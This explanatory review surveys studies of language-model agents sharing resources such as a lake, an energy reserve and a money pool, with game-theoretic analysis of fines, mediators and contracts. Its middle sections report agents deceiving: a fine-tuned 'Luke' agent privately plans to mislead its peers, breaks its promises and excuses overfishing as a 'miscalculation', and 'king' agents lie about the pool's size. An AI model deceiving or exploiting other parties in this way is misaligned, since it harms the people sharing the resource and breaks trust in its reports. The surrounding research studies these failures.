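Selfish members with b at 0.95 would have kept the reserve. To see why, suppose that at a ratio of 1.2, three members each switch off 0.46 kWh a night to hold the reserve at half full, and the fourth switches off nothing. The fourth gets to use an extra 0.46 kWh a night, but the reserve shrinks and runs out on the 22nd night. From then on, the fourth has to do without 2.75 kWh a night, six times what it would have given up by cutting back with the others.

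Count in units of one night's restraint. The fourth member saves one unit a night for 21 nights and then loses five extra units a night for good. Those amounts are worth

(1 − b²¹)/(1 − b) and 5b²¹/(1 − b)

today. With b at 0.95, the saving is worth 13 units and the loss 34, so overdrawing is a bad bargain even for someone who cares nothing about the other three. With b at 0.90, the saving is worth 9 and the loss between 5 and 6, and overdrawing pays. The two are equal when b is about 0.92.

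This calculation leaves out wear on the reserve and assumes the other three never react. The result of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' fuller calculation changes at almost the same point. At a ratio of 1.2, their open-access gap is 0.326 when b is 0.92, 0.038 when it is 0.93 and zero from 0.94 upwards. The gaps the models produced match those of selfish members with a discount factor between about 0.90 and 0.92, which is why the paper compares the agents to "impatient optimisers".

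Some of that impatience may have been reasonable, because the agents didn't know how long the run would last. An agent that guessed the run had a one-in-ten chance of ending after each night would be right to plan as if b were 0.90. A factor of 0.95 corresponds to an expected run of 20 nights, close to the actual 24, but nothing in the instructions suggested that number.

A further test in the same study shows that no single level of impatience fits the agents' behaviour. The researchers made the reserve refill quickly and raised demand to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. Selfish members with b at 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.193, but the gap was 0.63 for GPT and Gemini and 0.72 for Grok. Merely impatient agents would have responded to the faster refilling, but these agents did worse than before.

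The agents may not have understood how the reserve refilled. The instructions gave the next day's inflow but not the level at which inflow peaks, and the early GovSim models often failed until someone told them the limit. The agents may also have mistrusted one another. The open-access calculation finds one approximate equilibrium among simple, fixed plans, so it doesn't rule out another in which patient members all drain the reserve because each expects the rest to. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish between poor planning, misunderstanding and failed coordination. Like most GovSim runs, theirs never put different models in the same group.

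### Strategies written in advance

The energy agents made a new decision every round. Willis and colleagues instead asked models to choose a strategy once, before play began, which is closer to how a busy user would set up an assistant. A model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. The user can read the program before letting it act, and researchers can run hundreds of these programs together without calling the model again.

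Half the strategies came from a selfish instruction and half from a collective one, each worded in four ways (for example, "self-interested" for the first and "altruistic" for the second). Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies, as programs, per instruction for each of three games, or 9,216 in all. In the shared-resource game, when the instruction used the word "collective", all three models wrote programs that behaved more like the selfish ones than like those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial".

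In that game, n players draw on a stock S for 20 rounds. In each round a player chooses restraint and takes S/(2n), or chooses intensive use and takes twice as much. If everyone holds back, they take half the stock and it grows back completely. If everyone takes intensively, nothing is left and the game is effectively over. With c players holding back, the stock that remains is R = Sc/(2n), and the next round starts with

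R + 2R(1 − R/k),

up to the capacity k. Players see the stock and how many others held back in the last round, but not which ones.

To see how group size affects the incentives, suppose one player takes intensively in every round and the others always hold back. The table compares the players' totals after 20 rounds with what each would have earned if everyone had held back.

| Group size | Stock after one round | The intensive player | Each of the others |
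|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% of capacity | +15% | −42% |
| 64 | 99% of capacity | +97% | −1.5% |

In the large group, the intensive player nearly doubles its total and barely affects the others. A second player who copied it would also nearly double its total. In the group of four, the first intensive player gains only a little because it bears so much of the damage itself. A second would cut its own total almost in half, since two intensive players out of four destroy the stock. In a group of any size, the stock dies out if more than a third of the players always take intensively.

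The models' programs were more flexible than this, and most based their choices on how much stock was left. Willis and colleagues ran them in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 with every mixture of selfish and collective strategies from the same model, drawing 200 random groups for each mixture. They measured welfare efficiency, which runs from 0 for the worst possible total to 1 for the best. If everybody shows restraint in every round, the score is about 0.95 rather than 1, because the best plan also uses up the stock in the last round.

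Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of collective and selfish strategies. In groups of 64, even a group made up entirely of collective ones reached only about 0.5. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well together at every size, but their results in mostly selfish groups got worse as the groups grew. A developer who tested only small groups would have picked Gemini, which was the worst choice for large groups.

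### When users copy whatever earns more

Users of AI assistants can change their model or their instructions when they hear that somebody else's work better. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and either a selfish or a collective instruction. In every generation the users played four games in random groups. Each user then looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and instruction with probability

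1/(1 + e^(−β(their payoff − own payoff))),

with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. The number β sets how much success matters. In the main runs it was 1, so a user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and copied the best possible performer only 73 per cent of the time even after doing as badly as possible. Occasionally a user switched at random.

After 2,000 generations, welfare efficiency in the shared-resource game had settled at 91 per cent in groups of four and 15 per cent in groups of 64. Larger groups also did worse in the two other games. Efficiency was 65 per cent in small groups and 4 per cent in large ones when players paid into a common fund, and 57 per cent and 23 per cent when enough players had to contribute to prevent a disaster.

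In the large groups, switching to a selfish assistant could make sense for each user. It took more than a restrained one from whatever stock was left, so it looked like the better product, but the users who switched ended up with almost nothing to share.

Willis and colleagues suggest that restraint survives in small groups because some of them happen to consist entirely of users with collective instructions. Those groups do very well, and others copy their members. If half of all users are collective, about one in sixteen groups of four will be entirely collective, but practically no groups of 64 will be. This explanation depends partly on luck, which should matter less when users play more games before comparing results. Yet when the researchers raised the number of games from 4 to 16, efficiency hardly changed, at 90 and 14 per cent. The direct incentive to hold back is probably more important,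 since a player in a group of four bears much of the damage from its own overuse.

The outcome also depended less on collective instructions than the efficiency figures suggest, as the runs with different values of β show.

| How much success matters | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: efficiency | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little (β = 0.25) | 61% | 83% | 36% | 24% |
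| Main runs (β = 1) | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| A lot (β = 4) | 12% | 94% | 6% | 8% |

When users were most inclined to copy successful users, small groups had the fewest collective users and the best results. Under that condition, 87 per cent of all users had Gemini with a selfish instruction. Gemini's selfish programs were more likely than the other models' to hold back in the first round, and the stock is destroyed if every program takes too much in a single round. In small groups, a selfish program that avoids that mistake can be as good for the resource as a collective one. In large groups, stronger imitation led to fewer collective users and worse results.

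This supports the warning by Reid and colleagues for large groups, but not for small ones. It also means tests with four or five agents, including the energy study and GovSim, may make unregulated use look safer than it would be among hundreds of assistants.

The exact percentages are specific to an artificial game in which a player can only hold back or take double, so a group can't settle on slightly lower use, and a single bad round can end the game. All three models were small and cheap and ran at low reasoning effort. Gemini's improvement in the energy study suggests that more effort could change some of the strategies. The programs also stayed fixed during each game, whereas a real user might rewrite one after seeing the resource collapse.

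Imitation among users was also an assumption. The simulated users could learn roughly what a stranger's assistant had earned, and they switched freely, with no brand loyalty. Users who can't tell that they are getting worse deals, like those in Anthropic's marketplace experiment, would probably copy others less. Selfish instructions would then spread more slowly, but users would also be slower to abandon instructions that were ruining the resource.

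## What happens when the parties are unequal or one of them is greedy?

In most of the experiments so far, the agents had the same needs, the same rights over the resource and the same instructions. This makes equal shares the obvious agreement, and five fishers on a full lake can settle on 10 tons each with almost no discussion. Real principals differ in these respects. For example, one fishing company may need 16 tons a month to repay a loan, while another has other income and could stop fishing altogether. Many ways of dividing 50 tons would keep the lake full, and each company prefers a different one.

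An unequal division is also harder to keep to. With N equal fishers, overfishing pays when the discount factor b is below N/(N + 1). For a fisher entitled to a fraction s of the sustainable yield, the same calculation gives

b < 1/(1 + s).

The threshold is about 0.71 for a fisher with 40 per cent of the yield and 0.91 for one with 10 per cent. The fisher with the smaller share therefore has more reason to break the agreement. The fisher with the larger share has more reason to protect the lake, but language models given a dominant position often don't protect it.

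### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested what one selfish agent does to an established group. Four copies of GPT-4o, the best model in their 2024 comparison, shared the resource for three months, which gave them time to agree on a limit. A fifth agent then joined, with no knowledge of what had happened earlier. It was instructed to maximise its own profit without concern for the others' welfare. The researchers ran this test five times in each of GovSim's three settings.

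| | Five agents with equal instructions | Four agents and a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average total harvest per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Efficiency | 55.0% | 31.3% |
| Equality (100 = all equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Harvests above the sustainable level | 10.8% | 15.7% |

The survival rates correspond to 8 and 5 runs out of 15. If the newcomer made no difference, a drop at least that large would occur about one time in four. The average harvest fell by almost half, which is more striking. Overuse rose by only five percentage points because the measure counts harvests rather than tons, so a few very large harvests can ruin a resource without raising it much.

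Equality would have fallen a little anyway because the newcomer missed the first three months. If it had then taken the same 10 tons a month as everyone else, equality would have been about 96 after a year and 91 after six months. The newcomer's late arrival therefore probably explains only a small part of the fall to 71.7.

At least one run went better. The newcomer took a large amount in its first month, and the others explained their limit to it. It then cut back, although the group had no way to force it to.

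### An agent that breaks its promises

Kumar and colleagues changed one agent's training instead of its instructions. They put one of their Qwen agents, trained on documents about either helpful or exploitative users, in the lake scenario with four copies of the original model. All five had GovSim's usual instructions. In another run, the fifth agent had been trained on documents about AI systems that misbehave.

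| The fifth agent | Runs that reached month 12 | Average months | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the original | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 113 tons |
| Trained on helpful users | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 109 tons |
| Trained on misbehaving AI | 5 of 15 | 6.8 | – |
| Trained on exploitative users | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 34 tons |

The agent trained on exploitative users took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while the original copies took 10 each. In all 15 runs, its private reasoning that month included a plan to mislead the others. It later promised to stay within limits, but in 32 of 39 cases it then asked for more than it had promised.

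The other agents objected to the greedy agent's catch but believed what it told them. Kumar and colleagues print one full run, chosen because it shows this pattern clearly. The agent playing Luke took 25 tons in the first month. After two others complained, it suggested a limit of 15 tons each, and the group agreed that this was sustainable. The lake then held 70 tons, so the sustainable share was 7 tons each. The next month Luke asked for 25 tons again, three of the others took 14 each, and the lake was empty. Luke blamed a "miscalculation". Two of the others thanked it for its honesty, and the group then discussed how much to catch the following month.

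In another run, Luke's peers responded more sensibly, but the lake still collapsed in the fourth month. Luke took 30 tons in the first month and agreed to a 10-ton limit, but privately planned to take 12 because such a small excess would look like a mistake. If Luke caught what it planned, the stock figures imply that the other four cut back to just under 6 tons each over the next two months. If Luke had done the same, the stock would have stopped falling. Instead, it took advantage of their restraint and kept taking twice as much as they did.

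This was a poor result for Luke's principal too. Going by the averages for all 15 runs, the exploitative agent caught roughly 60 tons and each peer about 27, if the four peers caught similar amounts. An ordinary agent in its place would have caught about 113 tons. A principal would prefer the exploitative agent only if the principal was very impatient or cared more about beating its rivals than about its own catch. In the run just described, Luke's 69 tons in four months are worth more than 10 tons a month forever only if the discount factor is below about 0.82, which is close to the 5/6 at which five equal fishers are tempted to overfish.

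An agent could ruin the lake without deception. In 11 runs, the agent trained on misbehaving AI took more than 10 tons in the first month, and 10 of its 15 groups collapsed. Yet it never wrote down a plan to mislead anyone, broke its own promises in only 7 of 53 cases, and nearly always described its catch as cooperative in its private reasoning.

A rival principal would find it hard to predict this. Publishing the agents' instructions would not have helped, because all five had the same ones. The difference between the agents was visible in the first month's catches, but the peers only asked for better behaviour.

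### When one party can take whatever is left

Some parties have more power over a resource than others, as an upstream farm does over a river. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted an experiment that Elinor Ostrom ran with James Cox and James Walker. Four agents share a $120 pool for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The agents can't talk to one another, and they know how many rounds are left.

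An agent earns a third of every dollar it takes and a quarter of every dollar left in the pool. Taking $3 therefore earns it $1 and costs it 75 cents. Unlike fish in the lake, money left there pays everyone straight away, so the group would earn the most by never taking anything.

In the equal game, all four agents choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the other three games, three agents choose first, and the fourth sees what they took before it decides. In one of these games, the fourth agent is a "boss" with the same $30 limit as the others. In the other two, it is a "king" that can take everything that is left. In the last game, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it.

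Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. In every run, copies of one model played all four parts. The table shows how many runs lasted all 12 rounds, and the average number of rounds for four of the models.

| Game | Runs that survived | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.1-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 52 of 55 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
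| Boss | 36 of 55 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4.4 |
| King | 15 of 55 | 12 | 3.8 | 12 | 1.0 |
| King who may lie | 7 of 55 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Seven of the eleven models never survived a full game with a king who couldn't lie. The survival count understates how well some models did, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed twice in the game with a lying king, but both times the pool ran out only in the twelfth round, when there was no later round to save it for.

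A king that empties the pool early hurts its own interests. If the other three take $12 each, $84 remains. The king earns $28 by taking it all and $21 by taking nothing, so it gains $7 once and gives up its income from every later round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60 on average in the first round, and they failed their own principals as badly as they failed the others. The whole group, king included, earned about $42 in the entire game, while the average agent in the GPT-4o games earned $238.

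Poor arithmetic can't easily explain it either. When Borah asked six of the models directly whether to take the maximum at once or harvest sustainably for a higher total, they chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time. People in the original experiment showed more restraint, even though they had less reason to. Nineteen of them played the king for a single round, with no later rounds to save the resource for, and took $18.16 on average.

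In GPT-5's runs, the boss took close to its $30 limit every round, while each worker took about $9. Together they took $57, just below the $60 the pool can replace. The pool lasted because the workers held back, but the boss got most of the benefit. A worker who understood this might reasonably have asked for more, but had no way to do so.

Without the limit, both the king and the other three agents, now "peasants", contributed to the collapse of GPT-5's groups. The peasants took more than their sustainable share in almost two-thirds of their choices. People who read samples of GPT-5's reasoning classed 90 per cent of the workers' samples as cooperative, but only 35 per cent of the peasants'. Many of the peasants reasoned that holding back was futile because the king could take whatever they left. There were only about ten samples for each role in each game, but they suggest that the power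 to seize a resource can lead others to overuse it even before anyone exercises that power.

The boss and the king had the same goal and differed only in what they could take. For the six models that Borah analysed in most detail, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. In 30 matched pairs of runs, it lasted longer under the boss in 22 and longer under the king in one.

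Lying had a clearer effect on who got the money than on survival. Kings played by the same six models misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the others would take less. But the kings had been told that the announcement didn't need to be true, and the peasants had been warned of this. Average survival fell from 4.5 rounds to 3.8, a difference that could easily be chance. The kings also took a larger share of what remained, and payoffs became less equal.

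### Which words change the outcome

The word "king" might itself have prompted the models to behave like tyrants. Borah therefore repeated the king game with neutral names, such as "Agent D" for the king, and kept the rules the same. GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool almost immediately in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five. GPT-4o-mini's collapse therefore came from the rule that let the last agent take everything, not from the title.

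Other wording changes have large effects even when the rules stay the same. In the August 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, every fisher's instructions included scores from −1 to 1 for how the agents felt about each other, how much they trusted each other or how readily they followed each other's proposals. The instructions told the agents to consider these relationships in every decision. Three copies of one model shared the lake, with five runs per condition.

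Groups whose relationships were all friendly clearly outscored groups whose relationships were all hostile in 10 of 12 comparisons, across four models and three kinds of relationship. With GPT-4.1, the friendly groups scored more than 80 points higher on a 100-point scale. The two unclear results came from Qwen-3-32B.

GPT-4.1's gap seems to come mostly from hostility lowering its scores. In groups of five, its scores with friendly relationships were close to its scores with no relationships mentioned. Llama-3.3-70B benefited from friendly relationships in several arrangements, by as much as 41 points, while the other two models sometimes gained and sometimes lost. Stating that the agents were neutral towards one another, a fair description of companies that have never met, usually lowered the score, and did so in 11 of 12 comparisons with groups of three.

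An agent's role can matter more than the facts it hears. In *Framing the commons* (Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues, 2026), agents spoke for six firms of different sizes that draw on one river. The firms had to choose a 15-year water policy, either a flexible one that left each firm free to adapt and trade or a restricted one that set strict limits in dry seasons. The researchers ran eight discussions, all with one family of models.

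| How the researchers set up the discussion | Discussions | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Company experts | 3 | Flexible |
| Company experts, with warnings about drought and crop losses | 2 | Flexible |
| Company experts, with the tragedy of the commons named | 1 | Flexible |
| Landowners focused on short-term returns | 1 | Flexible |
| Landowners focused on the long-term health of the land | 1 | Restricted |

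Every vote was unanimous. The agents took the warnings seriously, but treated drought as something each firm could manage through trading, storage or different crops. Agents for small firms talked more about their firms' vulnerability than agents for large firms did, but voted the same way. That should worry a small firm's owner, because an agent that represented the firm's particular position might sometimes have disagreed with the rest. However, the restricted policy won only one discussion, and the agents only chose a policy and never operated under it, so the water could not run out.

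*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether a role can outweigh payoffs that an agent can see. Agents playing an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen each chose once between a green action and a selfish one. Payoffs favoured the green outcome in 41 of the 53 scenarios and the selfish outcome in the other 12. Four small open-weight models each played every scenario five times per condition, so the 12 selfish scenarios gave 60 runs per model in each condition.

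When the agents had descriptions of their characters' motives, they almost never reached the selfish outcome, even if they also had a full table of payoffs. With the table but no descriptions, Qwen-7B reached it in 65 per cent of runs and Qwen-32B in 90 per cent, while Llama-8B and Mistral-7B never did.

This doesn't prove that the industrialist's agent acted against its owner's interests. The selfish outcome required all four agents to choose selfishly, so one campaigning activist was enough to prevent it. The Qwen models also probably didn't simply follow the payoffs once the descriptions were removed. In scenarios where payoffs favoured the green outcome, removing the descriptions cut Qwen-32B's success from 96 per cent to 17 per cent. A model that read the payoff table correctly should have done well in both kinds of scenario. The game also had no stock to deplete and no second round,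 so it provides little evidence about how long a role would keep influencing an agent as its losses mounted.

The four studies are consistent with each other if wording matters mainly when it changes an agent's goal. A sentence about hostility or a role built around caring for the land changes the goal, but calling the agent a king or warning it about drought doesn't. Manoranjan and Gaikwad kept the title "Industrialist" in every condition, and removing only the description of motives changed what the Qwen models did.

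A principal can write such a sentence for its own agent but not for its rivals' agents. In the friendly groups of Shen and colleagues, the goodwill was mutual and every agent knew it. A company that tells only its own agent to trust the others might get the treatment Luke's peers got. The replacement experiment supports this, since one well-disposed agent added nothing to a group that was already managing the lake, while one exploitative agent ruined it every time. The boss's $30 limit didn't depend on goodwill, but Borah had written it into the rules. Rival principals would have to agree on a limit like that and find a way to enforce it.

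## Do contracts and mediators stop overuse?

Rival owners can together make restraint the better choice even for an agent that cares only about its own share, though no owner can make a rival's agent generous. Owners who will meet again can retaliate against overuse or pass on a record of who overused the resource. They can sign a contract, an enforced agreement that attaches payments or obligations to what they do. They can also hand their decisions to a mediator, a third party that follows a plan known in advance, or send programs that read one another's code before acting.

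### A fine on the lake

Suppose the discount factor b is 0.7 for all five fishers on the lake. That is below their patience threshold of 5/6, so each is tempted to take more than 10 tons. An extra ton gains its taker 1 now but costs each of the five a fifth of a ton in every later month. The taker's own loss is worth

(1/5) · 0.7/0.3 ≈ 0.47

today. The temptation is the difference, about 0.53. If the fishers sign a contract under which anyone who overfishes pays the others the value of 0.54 tons for each excess ton, overfishing no longer pays.

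The same rate deters the largest possible theft. A fisher who takes 60 tons while the others take 10 each has 50 excess tons and owes 27. That leaves 33, slightly less than the 33.3 that taking 10 tons a month forever is worth.

A fine of 0.54 doesn't fully compensate the others, who together lose about 1.87 for every excess ton. Charging the full 1.87 would help if needs differ. A company that must land 16 tons this month to repay a loan could then buy the extra 6 tons, and the others would be no worse off.

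The worst outcome can also still happen under the smaller fine. If the other four are emptying the lake this month, the fifth has no later yield to protect and loses only 0.54 tons to the fine for each extra ton it catches. All five then overfish, their fines cancel out, and each ends up with 20 tons and an empty lake. A fine of more than 1 ton per excess ton prevents this, because each would then lose by overfishing whatever the others do.

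Someone has to measure every boat's catch and the stock, which determines each fisher's allowance. The fishers who receive a share of the fines are a poor choice for this job, since they would profit from a false accusation.

The contract also needs someone to collect the fines. If an inspector checks each boat at random in one month out of four, the fine must be about four times as high, or 2.14 tons per excess ton. A fisher who took 60 tons would then owe 107, far more than it caught. If it can lose no more than its catch, it keeps the 60 tons three times out of four, or 45 on average, which is still more than it would get through restraint. The contract would work only if each fisher paid a large deposit in advance.

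### Retaliation in the same month

Repetition alone can't protect the lake when b is 0.7, because a fisher who breaks the agreement can take 60 tons before anyone responds.

A mediator can respond immediately. Suppose it announces that it will take 10 tons for each of the five fishers if they all hand it their decisions, but that if anyone stays out, it will ask for the whole lake on behalf of the rest. A fisher who stays out then competes with four others for all the fish and can expect about 20 tons. Joining is worth 10/(1 − b), which is more than 20 whenever b is above 1/2. Even a fisher who doubts that the others will join loses nothing by joining, because if any of them stays out, the mediator will ask for as much for that fisher as the fisher could ask for alone.

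Programs can do the same without a mediator. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each submit a program that can compare its own text with the others'. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they aren't. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so neither gains by switching. On the lake, the program would take 10 tons if all five texts matched and ask for everything if they didn't.

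Tennenholtz proves that programs that read each other's code can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The folk theorem gives a similar result for patient players who repeat a game forever, but the programs need only one round.

This program compares only text, so it would grab the whole lake if a rival's program behaved identically but contained one extra space. Language models might instead judge a program by what it does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models wrote programs for games in which players can inspect each other's code. The models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

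Reputation lets partners who weren't there retaliate against a cheat too. If an agent also lost 0.23 tons a month in other fisheries for each excess ton it took, that loss would remove the temptation at b = 0.7. This works only if the cheat's record follows it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, doubt that AI agents can sustain stable reputations, because people can start and stop them at will. A record attached to the agent's owner would be harder to escape.

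| Device | Five equal fishers can keep to 10 tons each if | Somebody must see | Somebody must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | b is at least 5/6 | Past catches | Nothing |
| Reputation | A cheat would lose enough elsewhere | Past catches and who made them | Nothing |
| Mediator | b is at least 1/2 | Who has joined | That members don't also fish for themselves |
| Matching programs | b is at least 1/2 | The programs' code | That each program runs as submitted |
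| Fine of 0.54 per excess ton | b is at least about 0.7 | The stock and each catch | Payment |

### Four devices and six models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts using the same language models. They first proved that all four can work in principle. If some combination of actions would leave every player better off than an equilibrium of the original game, each device makes that better result possible in a new equilibrium where no player would want to abandon its plan at any stage. With repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough, and reputation requires records of more than a partner's own past. In the proof, everyone plays the better combination and returns to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates.

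The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. In the games Tewolde and colleagues tested, everyone defecting and rejecting every contract is still an equilibrium, just as the five fishers can all empty the lake despite the smaller fine.

The four games are small. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other gains 2. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a common fund. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other until both reach $2.

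The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two models. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. Unlike GovSim and the energy study, the experiment put different models together in every possible combination and ran each combination three times.

In the repetition and reputation games, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. In the reputation games, agents changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done before. In one version, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. In the mediator and contract games, every agent wrote a proposal, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

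In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Device | Average payoff, all models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

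Without a device such as a contract or mediator, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. With one, the models cooperated more, but they most often justified their choices by their own payoff, so the improvement didn't depend on kindness.

Reputation did badly because the models rewarded a good record so little. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected, as the theory requires. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

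Repetition worked better, though not quite as the theory describes. In the prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance of another round between 70 and 90 per cent made little difference to how much the models cooperated. That chance acts like a discount factor, so this suggests the models were reciprocating out of habit more than calculating the value of future rounds. Such an agent might limit its catch from a lake even where calculation favours overfishing, but it might also retaliate when it would do better to forgive.

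Mediators and contracts worked well partly because one good proposal was enough. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Most of the mediators proposed for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. Some agents still refused to use the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option, but then picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". It scored 0.24 with mediators, while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85.

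The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which six models start out equally common and, over 1,000 steps, users move to those with above-average payoffs. Without a device, cooperators lose out to defectors and disappear. With a mediator, agents that delegate to it get the benefits of cooperation, while an agent that stays out gets the poor payoff of mutual defection. The movement of users therefore favours agents that use the device well.

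The same kind of copying ruined the large groups in Willis and colleagues' simulation, where users had no enforceable agreement. The *CoopEval* games have only two or three players, so they can't show whether a contract or mediator would have saved those groups.

Payoffs can also be unequal when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Claude's figure has a wide margin of error, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

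None of these games has a stock that players can deplete. Players who defect for several rounds can start cooperating later and lose nothing further, but fishers who empty their lake can't recover it. The figure for repetition probably overstates how well repetition would work in a fishery. This problem affects contracts and mediators less because the agents agree on them before they play.

### Contracts in the orchard

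The evidence closest to a fishery comes from reinforcement-learning agents. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) let agents agree to binding transfers of reward in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. An earlier version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), describes a contract for a simulated apple orchard, under which an agent that eats an apple with few other apples nearby transfers reward to the rest of the group.

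A contract takes reward from an agent as soon as it overuses the resource, as did the fines that envious agents imposed in Hughes and colleagues' study. The fines destroyed the reward they took, whereas the contract transfers it to the agents harmed by the slower regrowth.

Haupt and colleagues prove a stronger result than the one in *CoopEval*. Every equilibrium of the kind they study gives the group its highest possible total welfare, provided that the agents can observe everything relevant in the game, the set of contracts they can choose from is rich enough, and the contract can detect when an agent departs from the agreed behaviour. For agents with less information, Haupt and colleagues prove only that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare.

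The guarantee depends on one agent proposing the contract. The proposer can keep everything beyond the minimum the others would accept, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible. On the lake, each fisher can expect 20 tons if the talks fail and everyone takes as much as they can. At b = 0.7, 6 tons a month forever is also worth 20 tons. A proposer could therefore offer each of the others slightly more than 6 tons a month and keep nearly 26 for itself. The lake would stay full, but four of the five fishers would be hardly better off than if they had all emptied it.

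Giving everyone the power to write contracts doesn't necessarily stop overuse. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) discusses earlier work by Jackson and Wilkie on players who can each promise binding payments before a game. These players may use the payments to influence one another's choices, and an efficient result is not assured. Later proposals require the other players to accept a contract before it takes effect, or have the players build up their payments in small steps.

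The orchard contract also leaves the agents less to work out than a real negotiation would. The researchers chose which apples should carry a payment, and the agents settled only its size. Owners of a real fishery would first need to know which catches do the damage, and they might disagree.

### A mediator that members can trust

Another problem is that restraint by a mediator's members also benefits outsiders. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained mediators alongside self-interested learners that could join a mediator or act alone.

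In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a mediator that maximised its members' total reward was enough to produce cooperation. It learned to cooperate almost exclusively when both players had joined, and each joined about 96 per cent of the time. Without a mediator, the players almost never cooperated.

With three players, one can profit by staying out while the other two cooperate. Suppose each has one coin and may put it into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among all three. If two contribute, each of them gains 1/3 of a coin and the third player gains 4/3. If all three contribute, each gains 1, so the third player does better by staying out. The other two still do better than if they both stopped contributing.

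When only two agents join, the mediator can fix this by contributing for them just three-quarters of the time. The outsider's expected gain then falls to 1, the same as it would get by joining. When all three join, the mediator always contributes. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator to find such policies by adding two conditions. Members must do at least as well as they would alone, and outsiders must not do better than they would as members. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

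| Players | No mediator | Mediator that only maximises members' total | Mediator with the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The simpler mediator becomes almost useless with ten players, while the other still achieves most of the possible gain with 25. This is encouraging for larger groups, although these agents pay into a fund rather than harvest a stock. It also suggests that when one fisher stays out, a mediator only has to ease its restraint until staying out is no better than joining, rather than empty the lake.

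Agents also scored higher when they had to commit for longer. In a version played over many steps, three agents that could leave after every step scored 0.478 with the improved mediator. When they had to join for ten steps at a time, they scored 0.986 with the improved mediator and 0.963 with the simpler one. A longer commitment lets members accept a step that leaves them worse off if they benefit over the whole period. A fishing company might likewise agree to a season-long plan that keeps its boats in port for one month, though it would leave the plan that month if it could.

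An earlier proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that an ideal mediator exists applies only when the players are in symmetric positions, which rival owners rarely are. Owners would also have to reveal a lot, because this training method gives the mediator every agent's observations and rewards.

### When the agents write the contract

Wyse and colleagues let language models negotiate their own contract. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of red and blue squares. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each must give up a chip of a square's colour to enter it. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that fails to reach it gets nothing.

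The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves. But a player that no longer needs help can break its promise, much as a fisher could stop limiting its catch after others have let the stock recover. The researchers therefore had the players negotiate before play and tested three kinds of contract that the game enforced.

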